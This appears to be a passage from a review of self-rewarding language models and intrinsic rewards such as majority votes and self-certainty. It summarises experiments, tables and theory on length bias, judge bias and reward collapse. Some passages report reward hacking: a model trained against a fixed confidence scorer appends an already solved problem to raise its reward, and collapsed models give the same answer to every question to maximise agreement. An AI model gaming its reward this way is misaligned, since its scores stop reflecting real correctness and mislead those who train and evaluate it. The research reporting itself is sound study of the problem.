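Training must include the losing answers for the model to improve. When Yuan and colleagues left them out and added only 11,254 answers with perfect marks to the ordinary training data, the new model won 29% of its comparisons with the old one and lost 30%.

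### What the first rounds achieved

Yuan and colleagues count training on the seed data as the first of their three iterations, so only two rounds train the model on its own grades.

| | Iteration 1 (seed data) | Iteration 2 | Iteration 3 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Win rate against GPT-4 Turbo | 9.9% | 15.4% | 20.4% |
| Agreement with human rankings of answer pairs | 78.7% | 80.4% | 81.7% |
| Average answer length (characters) | 1,092 | 1,552 | 2,552 |
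| GSM8K | 60.3% | 59.3% | 57.7% |
| ARC-Challenge (science questions) | 57.5% | 54.5% | 53.1% |

The win rate comes from AlpacaEval 2, in which a version of GPT-4 compares a model's answers to 805 everyday prompts with those of GPT-4 Turbo. The win rate doubled, but the answers also became 2.3 times as long, and language models tend to rate longer answers higher. Yuan and colleagues acknowledge that length may have contributed. In a blind comparison on 50 prompts, they also preferred the later iterations' answers, which suggests that the gain was at least partly real.

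The model's judging improved much less than its win rate. Before it was trained on the seed grading examples, its rankings matched human rankings on 65.1% of pairs. Those examples raised this by 13.6 points and the two self-graded rounds added another 3.0, so most of the improvement came from people's rankings. When the researchers omitted the grading examples, the model gave most answers a 4, which left few usable pairs.

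Accuracy on GSM8K and ARC-Challenge fell slightly, and the win rate on mathematics and logic prompts did not rise. Yuan and colleagues conclude that the method mainly helps a model make better use of what it already knows. The loop also used an outside model, Claude 2, to compare successive versions during each round and decide when training should stop. One limitation they list is that they "only ran three iterations in a single setting".

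### Later rounds

*Bootstrapping Language Models with DPO Implicit Rewards* (Chen, Liu and colleagues, 2024) continued training models that had already trained on preference pairs from an outside dataset, and compared two ways of grading their answers. In the first, the model wrote a mark for each answer, as in the original loop. The second, called DICE, uses β · log[π(y | x) / π_ref(y | x)] as the grade. This "implicit reward" measures how much more likely the previous round of training made an answer, so the model does not have to write a verdict. DICE also penalises long answers and mixes some of the outside pairs into each round.

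Zhou, Guo and colleagues (2025), in *Self-Consistency of the Internal Reward Models Improves Self-Rewarding Language Models*, ran three rounds with Mistral 7B models, and *Meta-Rewarding Language Models* (2024) includes four rounds of ordinary self-rewarding as a baseline. The table shows length-controlled win rates on AlpacaEval 2, in per cent, which adjust for the evaluator's preference for long answers:

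| Experiment | Model | Grades | Start | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 | Round 4 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Chen and colleagues | Zephyr 7B | Written | 12.7 | 15.4 | 14.1 | 14.0 | – |
| | Zephyr 7B | Implicit | 12.7 | 19.0 | 20.7 | 14.0 | – |
| | Llama 3 8B | Written | 18.2 | 20.3 | 21.8 | 16.9 | – |
| | Llama 3 8B | Implicit | 18.2 | 25.1 | 27.6 | 20.6 | – |
| Zhou and colleagues | Mistral 7B | Written | 10.7 | 12.6 | 11.4 | 10.7 | – |
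| | Mistral 7B | Implicit | 10.7 | 10.4 | 12.5 | 14.2 | – |
| | Mistral 7B Instruct | Written | 23.5 | 26.7 | 24.8 | 24.0 | – |
| *Meta-Rewarding Language Models* | Llama 3 8B Instruct | Written | 25.5 | 26.9 | 30.4 | 34.9 | 35.5 |

In Chen and colleagues' experiments, the third round lowered the win rate for both models and both kinds of grade. With implicit rewards, it erased most of the gains from the first two rounds, and with written marks, it left Llama 3 8B worse than at the start.

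Chen and colleagues suspect that reusing the same prompts in every round caused the decline. The Llama 3 8B Instruct baseline, which kept improving for four rounds, used 5,000 newly drawn prompts in each. But Zhou and colleagues also drew new prompts at random for each round, and their models with written marks still got worse after the first, so new prompts may help but aren't enough.

Those losses are easy to miss because, without a correction for length, Mistral 7B Instruct's score rises in every round, from 16.1% to 26.1%, 27.2% and 28.4%. Its answers also grew from 1,549 to 2,871 characters, and when the evaluation corrects for length, the score falls in every round after the first. A preference for length would explain this growth, because longer candidates would win more often. In Chen and colleagues' first round, before they added the length penalty, winning answers were on average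 1,031 characters longer than losing ones.

### A judge that stands still

*Meta-Rewarding Language Models* attributes the levelling off to the judge, which ordinary self-rewarding never trains directly.

The proposed remedy has the model judge its own judgments. Llama 3 8B Instruct wrote seven answers to each prompt and scored each one 11 times. For the answer whose scores varied most, the model compared its judgments in pairs and decided which applied the scoring rubric better. The best and worst judgments became a preference pair for training the judge, alongside the usual pairs of answers. To limit answer length, the method preferred the shortest answer with a score near the highest and rejected the longest with a score near the lowest.

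Over four rounds, the length-controlled win rate rose from 25.5% to 27.9%, 32.7%, 35.5% and 39.4%. The baseline, which had the same length control but no judge training, ended at 35.5%.

It is less clear that a better judge was responsible. After three rounds, the two methods were only 0.6 points apart. Most of the final difference appeared in the fourth round, when neither method was training the judge. On 170 pairs of answers that GPT-4 had ranked, the final judge agreed with the ranking 57.4% of the time, compared with 56.0% for the original Llama model and 53.0% for the baseline. With so few pairs, those differences could easily be due to chance.

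When the model compared two judgments, it was also biased toward the one with the higher mark, preferring it 63% of the time before training and 98% after one round. Training on these choices raised the judge's average mark from 4.1 to more than 4.7 out of 5, which left little room to separate a good answer from a better one. The last two rounds of training therefore used only pairs of answers. Adding a second layer of judgment didn't solve the problem of an unreliable judge, because the same model did the judging in both layers.

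### Labels that claim too much certainty

When two answers are about equally good, the model still has to pick one as better, and direct preference optimisation treats that choice as certain. *CREAM* (Wang, He and colleagues, 2024) argues that models learn noise from such pairs and that the errors accumulate because each new model also grades the next round of answers.

Their remedy is to check whether the current model and its predecessor rank the same five answers in the same order. Let C be the share of answer pairs on which the two rankings agree, averaged over all prompts. The new loss is

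C · loss(best beats worst) + (1 − C) · loss(worst beats best)

With C = 0.9, training aims for 90% confidence in the winner instead of certainty. Because C is an average, the method treats every pair in a round the same and doesn't single out the doubtful ones.

Wang and colleagues used implicit rewards, because models of about 7 billion parameters graded poorly in writing. They measured average accuracy on five sets of science, common-sense and mathematics questions, in per cent, after one and two rounds:

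| Method | Llama 3 | Llama 2 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Before self-rewarding | 80.2 | 49.4 |
| Ordinary self-rewarding | 81.0 → 80.7 | 48.0 → 40.1 |
| Penalty for large changes | 81.0 → 81.8 | 48.4 → 48.1 |
| C set by hand | 80.9 → 81.3 | 48.2 → 50.0 |
| C from agreement (CREAM) | 81.7 → 83.4 | 48.8 → 50.5 |
| Outside reward model with known answers | 83.1 → 82.1 | 58.9 → 59.4 |

The weaker model lost more than nine points over two rounds of ordinary self-rewarding. CREAM prevented that loss, and simpler methods that only limited how strongly the model acted on its grades mostly prevented it too. A hand-set C came within about half a point of the full method on Llama 2. Wang and colleagues also extended training to five rounds and report that CREAM helped prevent deterioration.

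The last row shows how much useful information the model's own grades lacked. On Llama 2, CREAM gained about one point over the starting model, while training on grades from an outside reward model gained ten. On Llama 3, whose own grades were presumably better, CREAM scored higher than training on the outside grades.

Agreement between successive models isn't the same as accuracy, because versions of one model can easily share a mistake. In ordinary self-rewarding on Llama 3, successive models agreed on only 39% and then 46% of answer pairs, less than the 50% expected by chance. CREAM raised agreement to 73% and 92%, but its accuracy at ranking answers stayed at or below 70%.

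Zhou and colleagues found a similar inconsistency within a single model. In ordinary self-rewarding on Mistral 7B, the written marks and the implicit reward disagreed about the winner on roughly half of all pairs. If their errors are independent, they can disagree that often only if at least one of them performs at about chance. The written marks seem to have been the less accurate of the two. On RewardBench, a set of answer pairs with known preferences, they were right only about 50% of the time for Mistral 7B and 60% for the Instruct version.

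Their remedy trains the two judges to agree and uses only the pairs on which they agree for training. It also uses a length penalty and several versions of the judging prompt. Over three rounds, the length-controlled win rate of Mistral 7B rose from 10.8% to 24.9%, compared with 15.9% when an outside reward model supplied the grades. Mistral 7B Instruct rose from 22.1% to 28.8%, 34.8% and then 35.0%, so it barely improved in the third round. These are the largest improvements among the remedies that Zhou and colleagues compared, but no single part accounts for them. Leaving out the agreement training in the third round on Mistral 7B lowered its result by only 2.2 points.

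### Winners and losers that grow alike

A model that trains on its own grades can also run out of useful contrasts between good and bad answers. *Temporal Self-Rewarding Language Models* (2025) points out that as a model improves, nearly all of its answers receive high marks, so the best and worst of a batch become hard to tell apart. Training raises the probability of the best answer and lowers that of the worst, so the more the two have in common, the more these changes cancel and the less the model learns.

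The proposed remedy takes the losing answers from a past version of the model and the winning answers from a future version. Using only the past model's answers improved substantially on ordinary self-rewarding. They contributed more than the future model's answers, which makes sense if the later rounds lack clear losers.

Losing answers from an older model provide a clearer contrast, but they may miss the current model's mistakes. Chen and colleagues show that direct preference optimisation can reduce its loss to zero on the training pairs without lowering the probability of any other bad answer. If the current model has a fault that its predecessor lacked, the predecessor's answers won't contain it, and training may not correct it.

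*Language Imbalance Driven Rewarding for Multilingual Self-Improving* (Yang, Wu and colleagues, 2024) describes a training loop in which the contrast between preferred and rejected answers visibly fades. Llama 3 8B Instruct answered much better in English than in other languages, so the method could rank its answers by language without a judge. For a Russian prompt, it preferred the model's own translation of its English answer to the answer the model wrote directly in Russian. In the first round, the new model's wins over the old one exceeded its losses by 61.5 percentage points in Russian and 15.3 in English. In the second, the gains in the other training languages shrank, while English gained another 14.6 points. Yang and colleagues expect the method to saturate as the gap between languages closes, because that gap is the source of the reward.

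### Marks too coarse for mathematics

A single score for a long solution does little to show which steps were good or bad. Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Process-based Self-Rewarding Language Models*, tested this with GPT-4o as the judge. Its agreement with human evaluation was 0.32 when it scored whole mathematical solutions and 0.88 when it compared two possible next steps.

They therefore moved the grading to individual steps. At each point in a solution, the model writes six possible next steps and compares them in pairs. The step that wins most often becomes part of the solution, and together with the step that wins least often it forms a preference pair. They ran three rounds on two Qwen2.5-Math models and measured average accuracy on six sets of mathematics problems:

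| Model | Grading | Before | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 7B | Whole answers | 51.9% | 50.2% | 51.1% | 53.1% |
| 7B | Steps | 51.3% | 53.8% | 54.2% | 55.7% |
| 72B | Whole answers | 57.1% | 58.7% | 58.5% | 55.8% |
| 72B | Steps | 55.9% | 59.4% | 59.3% | 60.6% |

Grading by steps did better for both models, but the gains are less certain than the averages suggest. Two of the six sets, AIME 2024 and AMC 2023, together contain only 70 problems but count for a third of the average. The 72B model solved eight more of those problems after three rounds, which accounts for about four fifths of the improvement in its average. On MATH, a much larger set, the 72B model gained one point and the 7B model gained 3.8.

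Most of the models' judging skill also came from outside the loop. Before it began, Zhang and colleagues trained both models on about 4,200 comparisons of solution steps, made with OpenAI's o1 and a separate judge trained on PRM800K, a collection of human verdicts on such steps. This raised the 7B model's accuracy at comparing steps from 57.2% to 92.8%, and the 72B model's from 73.4% to 95.6%. Three rounds of self-rewarding then taught the models to solve more problems, but their judging accuracy didn't improve, ending at 92.2% and 95.6%.

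### A guarantee of consistency

Fu, Wang and colleagues (2026) give a more favourable account in *Why Self-Rewarding Works*. They prove a limit on how badly repeated self-rewarding can fail, and conclude that it can overcome a poor starting model. The reward in their theory is the log probability the model assigns to an answer, so answers the model was already more likely to write score higher. This reward measures the model's confidence and doesn't involve a written judgment.

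The proof relies on three assumptions. First, training can reach the ideal result of an update. Second, for every prompt and in every round, the model's most likely answer has a probability of at least some c > 0. Third, the logarithm of the ratio of that answer's probability to the runner-up's is always at least some γ > 0.

The quality of the starting model enters through κ₀, the average over prompts of 1 divided by the probability of its most likely answer. If that probability is always 1%, κ₀ is 100. A high value describes a model that spreads its probability thinly over many answers. Fu and colleagues first show that on some hard problems, a single round with n training examples must fail on a share of prompts that grows with √(κ₀/n). They then show that after T rounds, leaving out constants and logarithmic factors, the failure rate is at most

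(1 / (γδ√n)) · [ 1/√c + √κ₀ / (1 + √(nc))^((T−1)/2) ]

"Failure" means that the final model gives its own most likely answer a probability of 1 − δ or less. Using more examples per round lowers the whole bound. The term containing κ₀ also shrinks exponentially with each round, so the starting model's influence on the bound fades. Fu and colleagues connect this with experiments in which gains came early and then levelled off.

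The starting model's influence fades less than it appears to. Fu and colleagues define c as the lowest probability over all rounds, including the starting model, so κ₀ can't exceed 1/c. The second term in the brackets is therefore never larger than the first, even after one round, and all later rounds together can at most halve the bound. A poor starting model still makes c small, and more rounds don't reduce that effect.

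For long answers, c can be extremely small. If the most likely next word has a probability of 0.9 at each of 100 steps, the whole text has a probability of about 0.003%. With γ = 1 and δ = 0.1, and again leaving out constants, the bound would rule nothing out until each round had nearly four million examples, while the experiments above used thousands.

The bound concerns the model's confidence in its own top answer, whether or not that answer is right. Fu and colleagues write that the early rounds are "not aimed at fitting an external true preference" and instead make the model consistent with itself. They expect this stability to prepare the model for effective learning, but the theorem includes no measure of correctness, so it cannot show this.

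The earlier voting example shows that a model can become more consistent while becoming less accurate. Suppose a model gives the right answer 25% of the time and one wrong answer 40% of the time, and divides the rest equally among seven other wrong answers. With this reward and a penalty of β = 1, the ideal update squares each probability and rescales the total to one. Over three rounds, the most common wrong answer rises from 40% to 67%, 87% and 98%, while the right answer goes from 25% to 26%, 13% and 2%. The model meets the conditions on c and γ throughout.

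## What happens when the reward is the model's own agreement or confidence?

A model rewarded for agreeing with itself or for being confident usually becomes more accurate at first, sometimes as quickly as a model trained on the right answers. If training continues on a large set of problems, the typical result is reward collapse, in which the reward keeps rising while accuracy falls, in some runs almost to zero. These rewards are called intrinsic because a program computes them from the model's own samples or probabilities, without a known answer or a written grade.

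### Rewards for agreement

The majority-vote reward in *TTRL* is 1 for an answer that matches the vote and 0 for any other. Zuo and colleagues drew 64 answers to each question in a benchmark, trained on 32 of them, and then tested the model on the same questions. The model never saw the right answers. The table gives accuracy in per cent before and after training:

| Model | AIME 2024 | AMC | MATH-500 | GPQA-Diamond |
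| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 12.9 → 40.2 | 35.6 → 68.1 | 46.7 → 83.4 | 29.1 → 27.7 |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 7.9 → 24.0 | 32.6 → 59.3 | 55.8 → 83.2 | 33.2 → 37.7 |
| Llama 3.1 8B Instruct | 4.6 → 10.0 | 23.3 → 32.3 | 48.6 → 63.7 | 30.8 → 34.1 |
| Qwen3-8B | 26.9 → 46.7 | 57.8 → 69.1 | 82.3 → 89.3 | 48.1 → 53.0 |

Part of the gain probably came from shorter replies that stated the answer properly. Before training, Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B solved 25.9% of the easiest MATH-500 problems but 36.3% of the medium ones, which is hard to explain by ability. It also wrote its longest replies to the easiest problems, averaging 2,339 tokens with a cap of 3,072. After training, it solved 71.2% of the easiest problems, and its replies to them averaged 624 tokens. The original model had probably often rambled or failed to state its answer properly, and rewarding agreement discourages this because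 garbled replies rarely agree with each other. The gain was 45.4 points on the easiest problems and 16.8 on the hardest.

DeepSeek-R1-LLaMA-8B's accuracy on AIME 2024 rose from 51.7% to 69.2%, a gain of about five of the 30 problems. Tidier answers are a less likely explanation for this gain, because the model had already been trained extensively in reasoning.

The method works on AIME even though the majority answer was right on only 37% of the problems when Qwen2.5-Math-7B began training. Zuo and colleagues attribute this to what they call a "lucky hit", in which an answer gets the correct reward even though the vote chose a wrong answer. Suppose a model gives the right answer to a problem 10% of the time, one wrong answer 17% of the time, and many other wrong answers the rest of the time. The 17% answer wins the vote, but the other wrong answers still correctly get a reward of 0, so 73%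 of the rewards are right. In the AIME experiment, 92% of the rewards were right at the start of training.

This figure can be high even when the model learns nothing from the reward. If a model is right 13% of the time, a reward of 0 for every answer would be correct 87% of the time. In the example above, only wrong answers earn a reward, so useful learning on that problem would have to come from other problems where the vote was right.

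### Rewards for confidence

Confidence rewards don't require answers that a program can compare. Zhao, Kang and colleagues (2025), in *Learning to Reason without External Rewards*, introduced a method called Intuitor, which rewards a model's self-certainty. At each step of a reply, the model assigns a probability to every token in its vocabulary. Self-certainty measures how far these probabilities are from being equal, averaged over the T tokens of the reply:

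self-certainty = (1/T) · Σ KL(U ‖ p_t)

Here p_t is the model's distribution over the next token at step t, U is the distribution that gives every token the same probability, and KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how much two distributions differ. With a vocabulary of four tokens, equal probabilities give a score of 0, and probabilities of 97%, 1%, 1% and 1% give a score of about 2.1.

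Entropy minimisation is a close relative. Its reward is

−(1/T) · Σ H(p_t)

where H is entropy, a measure of uncertainty. In the four-token example, entropy falls from 1.39 to 0.17 as the model becomes more confident.

Zhao and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-3B on 7,500 problems from MATH with three different rewards. LiveCodeBench is a set of programming problems, and CRUXEval-O asks a model to predict what a short program will output. The table gives accuracy in per cent:

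| Reward | GSM8K | MATH-500 | LiveCodeBench | CRUXEval-O |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Before training | 67.3 | 54.4 | 9.3 | 23.6 |
| Right answers | 82.6 | 63.6 | 8.5 | 34.1 |
| Majority vote | 82.0 | 63.6 | 8.6 | 29.9 |
| Self-certainty | 79.2 | 61.2 | 15.3 | 41.6 |

On mathematics, rewarding self-certainty produced most of the gain that came from rewarding correct answers, and rewarding agreement with the majority vote produced nearly all of it. Rewarding self-certainty worked best on code, although the training problems contained no code. Zhao and colleagues suggest that rewarding the whole reply, instead of only its final answer, encourages a model to explain its reasoning before answering.

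Some of the largest gains again come partly from learning the expected format. Qwen2.5-1.5B rose from 0.2% to 71.1% on GSM8K, but it had initially responded to chat-style prompts with repetitive nonsense. *Maximizing Confidence Alone Improves Reasoning* (2025), which tests entropy minimisation on several model families, likewise reports very large gains for Qwen2.5-Math models that initially scored near zero because they struggled to follow instructions. It also reports improvements for models that already followed instructions well.

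A model can learn to exploit a confidence reward if the scorer stays fixed. Zhao and colleagues used the original model to score the replies of the model being trained. After about 100 updates, the trained model learned to append a second, already solved problem to its answer. The extra text was easy to predict and raised the reward, while accuracy collapsed. This didn't happen when the model being trained scored its own replies, which meant the scorer changed during training too.

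### How accuracy collapses

In *Can Large Reasoning Models Self-Train?*, Shafayat, Tajwar and colleagues (2025) used majority-vote rewards to train Qwen2.5-Math-7B on 919 problems from past AIME competitions, 12,000 from MATH, or 17,398 from DAPO, a set of mostly competition problems. They tested it on separate problems from AIME 2024, AIME 2025 and AMC.

Accuracy roughly doubled at its peak with each training set. With AIME and MATH, the peak matched the accuracy from training on the right answers. With DAPO, accuracy peaked after 400 to 600 updates, at about 75% of the final accuracy from training on the right answers, and then fell. Training on MATH for more than two passes through the problems also ended in collapse.

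The reward jumped as accuracy fell. The collapsed model wrote nearly random text followed by the same final answer, almost regardless of the question. This maximizes a majority-vote reward, since a model that answers 7 to every question always gives the majority answer.

He, Zuo and colleagues (2026), in *How Far Can Unsupervised RLVR Scale LLM Training?*, tested whether better settings could prevent this. (RLVR stands for reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards.) They trained Qwen3-1.7B-Base on DAPO with five intrinsic rewards, and tuned the settings separately for each one:

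| Reward | What earns a high reward | How training went wrong |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Majority vote | The most common final answer | Gradual decline |
| Self-certainty | Next-token probabilities far from equal | Gradual decline |
| Probability | A high product of all token probabilities | Very short replies |
| Average log probability | Tokens that are likely on average | Repetitive text |
| Token-level entropy | Low average uncertainty | Repetitive text |

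These rewards fail in different ways because of how they are calculated. Every extra token lowers the total probability of a reply, so rewarding total probability favours short replies. Averaging over tokens removes that advantage, but then a model can raise its score by repeating itself, because repeated text is easy to predict.

With majority voting, the model at first matched or exceeded the accuracy of one trained on the right answers. He and colleagues varied the sampling temperature, the batch size, the penalty for moving away from the original model and the number of samples per problem. These settings affected how soon accuracy fell, but nearly every run eventually got worse. Even the most stable combination they found collapsed after about 1,000 updates, or roughly four passes through the data.

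They conclude that all intrinsic rewards follow this pattern of rise and fall. Their evidence supports a narrower claim, because they did most of the tuning on a single 1.7-billion-parameter model. In a comparison of models, the base version of Qwen2.5-1.5B had almost no correct rewards left by update 200. DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B, which had been trained on long reasoning, kept more than 80% of its rewards correct throughout, though it might still have collapsed in a longer run.

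How long a model can train on its own majority vote before collapsing may help predict how much it would gain from ordinary training on right answers. He et al. recorded the update at which fewer than 1% of majority-vote rewards were correct, meaning that the model had settled almost entirely on wrong answers. Across seven Qwen, Llama and OLMo models, those that collapsed later also tended to gain more from ordinary training. Finding the collapse point took 1.19 billion tokens for all seven models, compared with 6.66 billion for the full ordinary training.

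With settings chosen to speed up collapse, three of the seven models collapsed within 22 updates and the other four lasted between 112 and 195. The correlation may therefore mostly reflect a difference between these two groups. He and colleagues describe the measure as needing no known answers, but they define it as a comparison of each reward with the true one, which requires known answers.

### The mathematics of a growing majority

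He and colleagues trained Qwen3-1.7B-Base separately on each of 25 problems from MATH-500, using average log probability as the reward. On 22 problems, the model's greedy answer stayed right or stayed wrong, and the model became more confident in it. Two answers changed from wrong to right, and one changed from right to wrong.

The same thing happens in theory with majority voting. Under a penalty of strength β, the ideal update described earlier changes the majority answer's probability from p to

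p′ = p · e^(1/β) / (p · e^(1/β) + 1 − p)

This is the same as multiplying its odds, p/(1 − p), by e^(1/β). Suppose that a model gives a wrong answer 45% of the time, the right answer 35% of the time, and a scattering of other answers 20% of the time. With β = 1, each full update multiplies the odds of the majority answer by about 2.72:

| Answer | Start | After one update | After two | After three |
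| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Wrong majority answer | 45% | 69% | 86% | 94% |
| Right answer | 35% | 20% | 9% | 4% |
| Other answers | 20% | 11% | 5% | 2% |

He and colleagues prove that this process ends with the model giving the majority answer every time, if the majority answer never changes and each update makes meaningful progress. Near the end, each full update multiplies the remaining probability of all other answers by about e^(−1/β), which is 0.37 when β = 1. In practice, each round of training achieves only part of a full update. They trained on four problems separately, using 1,024 samples for each vote. The majority answer's share was between 7% and 15% after the first update and between 98.5% and 99.8% after 50.

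The compounding in the table occurs only if β penalizes changes from the latest model. If the penalty instead keeps the model close to its original version, as in the experiments by Zhao and Shafayat and their colleagues, the ideal solution for a fixed reward of this kind gives the majority answer a probability of 69%, and further updates would not raise it. But this offers little protection at the β values they used, which were 0.005 for Zhao and colleagues and 0.001 for Shafayat and colleagues. Even 0.005 multiplies the odds of the majority answer by e^200, so the ideal solution gives that answer virtually all the probability.

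The assumption of a stable majority is harder to satisfy. *On the Reliability of Majority-Vote Pseudo-Labels in Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* points out that a vote can be wrong because the model's most likely answer is wrong, or because chance produces a different winner in a small sample. More samples fix only the second problem. In the example above, a vote among eight samples, the number He and colleagues normally used, would pick the right answer more than a third of the time. Chance can therefore produce a correct vote early in training even when the model's most likely answer is wrong, or an incorrect vote on a problem the model would have got right.

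Huang, Block and colleagues (2024) give a more general account of this process in *Self-Improvement in Language Models*. They define sharpening as anything that shifts a model towards responses it gives a higher "self-reward", such as a higher probability. Sharpening helps if those responses are also better. A model can have "hidden knowledge" if its self-reward tracks quality but its best responses are hard to find. For instance, the most likely complete solution may be rare among ordinary samples, and choosing the most likely word at every step doesn't always find it. Training can make such solutions appear at the first attempt, which saves the computation needed to search for them.

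This explains how a model can improve without learning anything new. Huang, Block and colleagues state that this kind of self-improvement cannot create information that isn't already in the model. They also find that drawing fresh samples during training can make it less necessary for the original model to give good responses a reasonable probability.

Sharpening the model's answers to each problem separately would not cause collapse, however. Suppose a model is right in 50% of its individual samples, and its majority answer is right on 60 of 100 problems. If the model came to always give its original majority answer, accuracy would rise to 60% and stay there. It would do worse on the 40 problems with a wrong majority, but its gains on the other 60 would be larger. A mismatch between confidence and correctness, to which He and colleagues attribute collapse, would by itself leave accuracy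 at the level of the original majority vote.

Real training departs from this prediction in both directions. In one of Zuo and colleagues' experiments, Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B ended more than 20 points above its original majority-vote accuracy on AMC. Shafayat and colleagues' model fell far below its peak on DAPO. Majority answers must have changed during training in both cases, probably because the model trains on many problems at once and learning from one changes its answers to the others.

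### Why more problems can make training less stable

He et al. found that collapse depends on the number of training problems. They trained Qwen3-1.7B-Base with majority voting on 32, 128, 512, 2,048, 8,192 or 16,384 DAPO problems, for 600 updates each. Training was stable with 128 or fewer problems and collapsed with 512 or more. When they repeated the three smallest sizes with different random seeds, none of the runs on 32 problems collapsed and all of the runs on 512 did.

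This is the opposite of ordinary overfitting, where more data usually makes training safer. With 32 problems, the model's answers to each one quickly became unanimous, but the model changed little overall. Its distribution ended half as far from the original model's as with 512 problems.

Once a model gives the same answer in every sample for a problem, the rewards are all equal and the model can learn nothing more from that problem. Shafayat and colleagues suggest that this is why training on a small set of problems stabilises, whereas a large set keeps supplying problems on which the model still disagrees with itself. Over time, the easiest way to increase agreement across the large set is to give the same answer to every problem.

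Ding (2026), in *Collective Dynamics of Self-Reinforcement*, turned a similar idea into a mathematical model. It has N problems, each with two possible answers. The model's preference on problem i is

z_i = u_i + λv

where z_i is the log-odds of the first answer, so that 0 means an even split and a positive value favours that answer. The parameter u_i affects only problem i, while v affects every problem. In a language model, v could stand for a preferred number, a habit of format or anything else that moves many answers in the same direction. The coupling λ determines how strongly v affects each problem.

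With N problems, each contributes 1/N of the training signal, so its own parameter changes more slowly as N grows, while the shared parameter collects the signal from all N. He and colleagues ran 600 updates of 32 problems each, so the model saw every problem 600 times when there were 32, but only about once when there were 16,384. In both cases, shared habits received a full signal at every update. In Ding's model, λ applies both when a problem changes the shared parameter v and when v changes the other problems. With λ = 0.1, v moves a problem as much as the problem's own parameter does once there are 1/λ² = 100 problems, provided that they all push in the same direction.

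At first, they don't. Half the problems lean towards each answer, so their effects on v cancel out, apart from small random imbalances in the training batches. What happens to an imbalance depends on how confident the model is. With three samples per vote, the average push on a problem towards its majority answer is

F(z) = p(1 − p)(2p − 1)

where p is the probability of the first answer. While p is between about 21% and 79%, a small shift towards that answer strengthens the push in the same direction, so a shared imbalance grows. Outside that range the push weakens, and the imbalance shrinks. Training is thus a race between individual problems becoming confident in their own answers and a shared habit taking over. More problems slow the first process without slowing the second.

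Ding derives the approximate number of problems at which the shared habit wins:

N_c ≈ ln(1/δ) / (λ² · ln[F*/F(a)])

Here δ is the size of the initial random imbalance, a is the initial confidence in log-odds, and F* is the largest value of F, about 0.096. With a = 0.5, the model gives its preferred answer 62% of the time and F(a) is about 0.058, so the logarithm in the denominator is about 0.51. The numerator, estimated from simulations, is about 2.6. With λ = 0.1, the critical number is 2.6 / (0.01 × 0.51), or roughly 500 problems.

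In the simulations themselves, the threshold for these values was 536 problems. In runs that collapsed, the reward reached 0.999 while accuracy fell from 80% to 50%, which is chance level with two possible answers. Raising the coupling from 0.035 to 0.28 lowered the threshold from 5,750 problems to 60, while increasing the batch size from 8 to 128 only about doubled it. In the simplest version, a model that starts with log-odds above 1.32 on every problem never collapses, however many problems there are.

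The threshold of roughly 500 appears to match He and colleagues' result closely, but it depends on λ = 0.1, a value Ding chose rather than measured in a language model, so the match isn't independent evidence. The theory's qualitative predictions are more useful. Problems the model answers confidently should resist a shared habit, which fits Shafayat and colleagues' finding that training on only the easiest third of DAPO delayed collapse, whether they chose the problems by accuracy or by how often the samples agreed.

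Ding also tested the idea on a small Transformer, the type of neural network that underlies language models. Its task was to decide whether the first three of six digits had a larger sum than the last three. One version was designed so that swapping the two halves always reversed its preference. This removed any shared push towards one answer, and the network never collapsed. Collapse returned when Ding added such a push back in, and a strong enough push caused it in nearly every run. This is good evidence that shared parameters can cause the problem.

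Predicting when collapse would happen was harder. Forecasts based on the initial network were correct about 71% of the time, no better than always predicting collapse, though they ranked the risks well. One network with a predicted risk of almost zero collapsed in 17 of 42 runs. A bonus for keeping the two answers equally common stopped the network from giving one answer to everything. Its accuracy still fell to chance because it settled on another rule unrelated to the task. Ding did not test a pretrained language model.

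### Stopping early and training on small sets

The simplest remedy for collapse is to stop training before it happens. In Shafayat and colleagues' experiments, accuracy on all the test sets peaked at about the same point in training, and a labelled sample of 1% of DAPO was enough to find that point. This method requires some known answers, but far fewer than ordinary training does.

They also took majority answers from the original model and kept them fixed as pseudo-labels throughout training. This was much more stable than updating the votes and worked about as well. The result is compatible with Zhao and colleagues' finding that a fixed scorer is easier to exploit, because their scorer rewarded confidence, which a model can raise by adding predictable text. A model cannot change stored answers, and giving the same answer to every problem would match few of them.

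Fixed labels aren't a complete safeguard either. He and colleagues computed rewards once for 1,024 problems and then made 1,024 updates without drawing new samples. The majority-vote reward reached its maximum, while accuracy on all three test sets fell to zero. They designed this as an extreme test, with many more updates per sample than in normal training.

A small training set is enough for some purposes. He et al. trained Qwen3-1.7B-Base on the 40 problems of AMC 2023 without their answers. Accuracy rose on those problems and on AIME 2024, then levelled off without collapsing. They see adaptation to a small test set as a safe and practical use of intrinsic rewards, and Zuo et al. developed TTRL for the same use.

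The benefit looks smaller when majority voting is the baseline. Shafayat and colleagues compared majority votes among 32 answers before and after training on a test set, and found noticeable but fairly limited gains, which were larger on larger sets. Zuo and colleagues report that individual answers after training beat majority votes among 64 answers from the original model by a considerable margin. But on AIME 2024 they trained for 80 episodes, with 64 samples per problem for each vote. If an episode is one pass through the problems, training used about 5,000 samples per problem, compared with 64 for a single vote. The extra sampling makes more sense if the trained model will answer many similar questions later.

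Training on a small set of problems can help even when the labels are wrong. He and colleagues selected 32 problems on which the original model's most common answer was wrong and made up more than 40% of its samples. After 100 updates, the most common answer was still wrong on all 32, but accuracy on AIME 2024 and AMC 2023 had risen. In another experiment, training on any one of six problems with mostly wrong rewards led the model to solve two problems it had not trained on. Those two were the only ones that had changed from wrong to right in the earlier test of 25 problems, so they may have been unusually easy to correct.

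### Gains from random rewards

If wrong labels can raise accuracy, an early gain doesn't prove that agreement or confidence reliably indicates the right answer. Shao and colleagues went further in 2025 and used rewards unrelated to the answers. According to *Checking the Checkers* (2026), a review of noisy rewards, random rewards raised the accuracy of Qwen2.5-Math-7B on MATH-500 by 21.4 points, compared with 29.1 points for correct rewards. Llama and OLMo2 models improved little or got worse, and Qwen's gains largely disappeared on AIME 2025.

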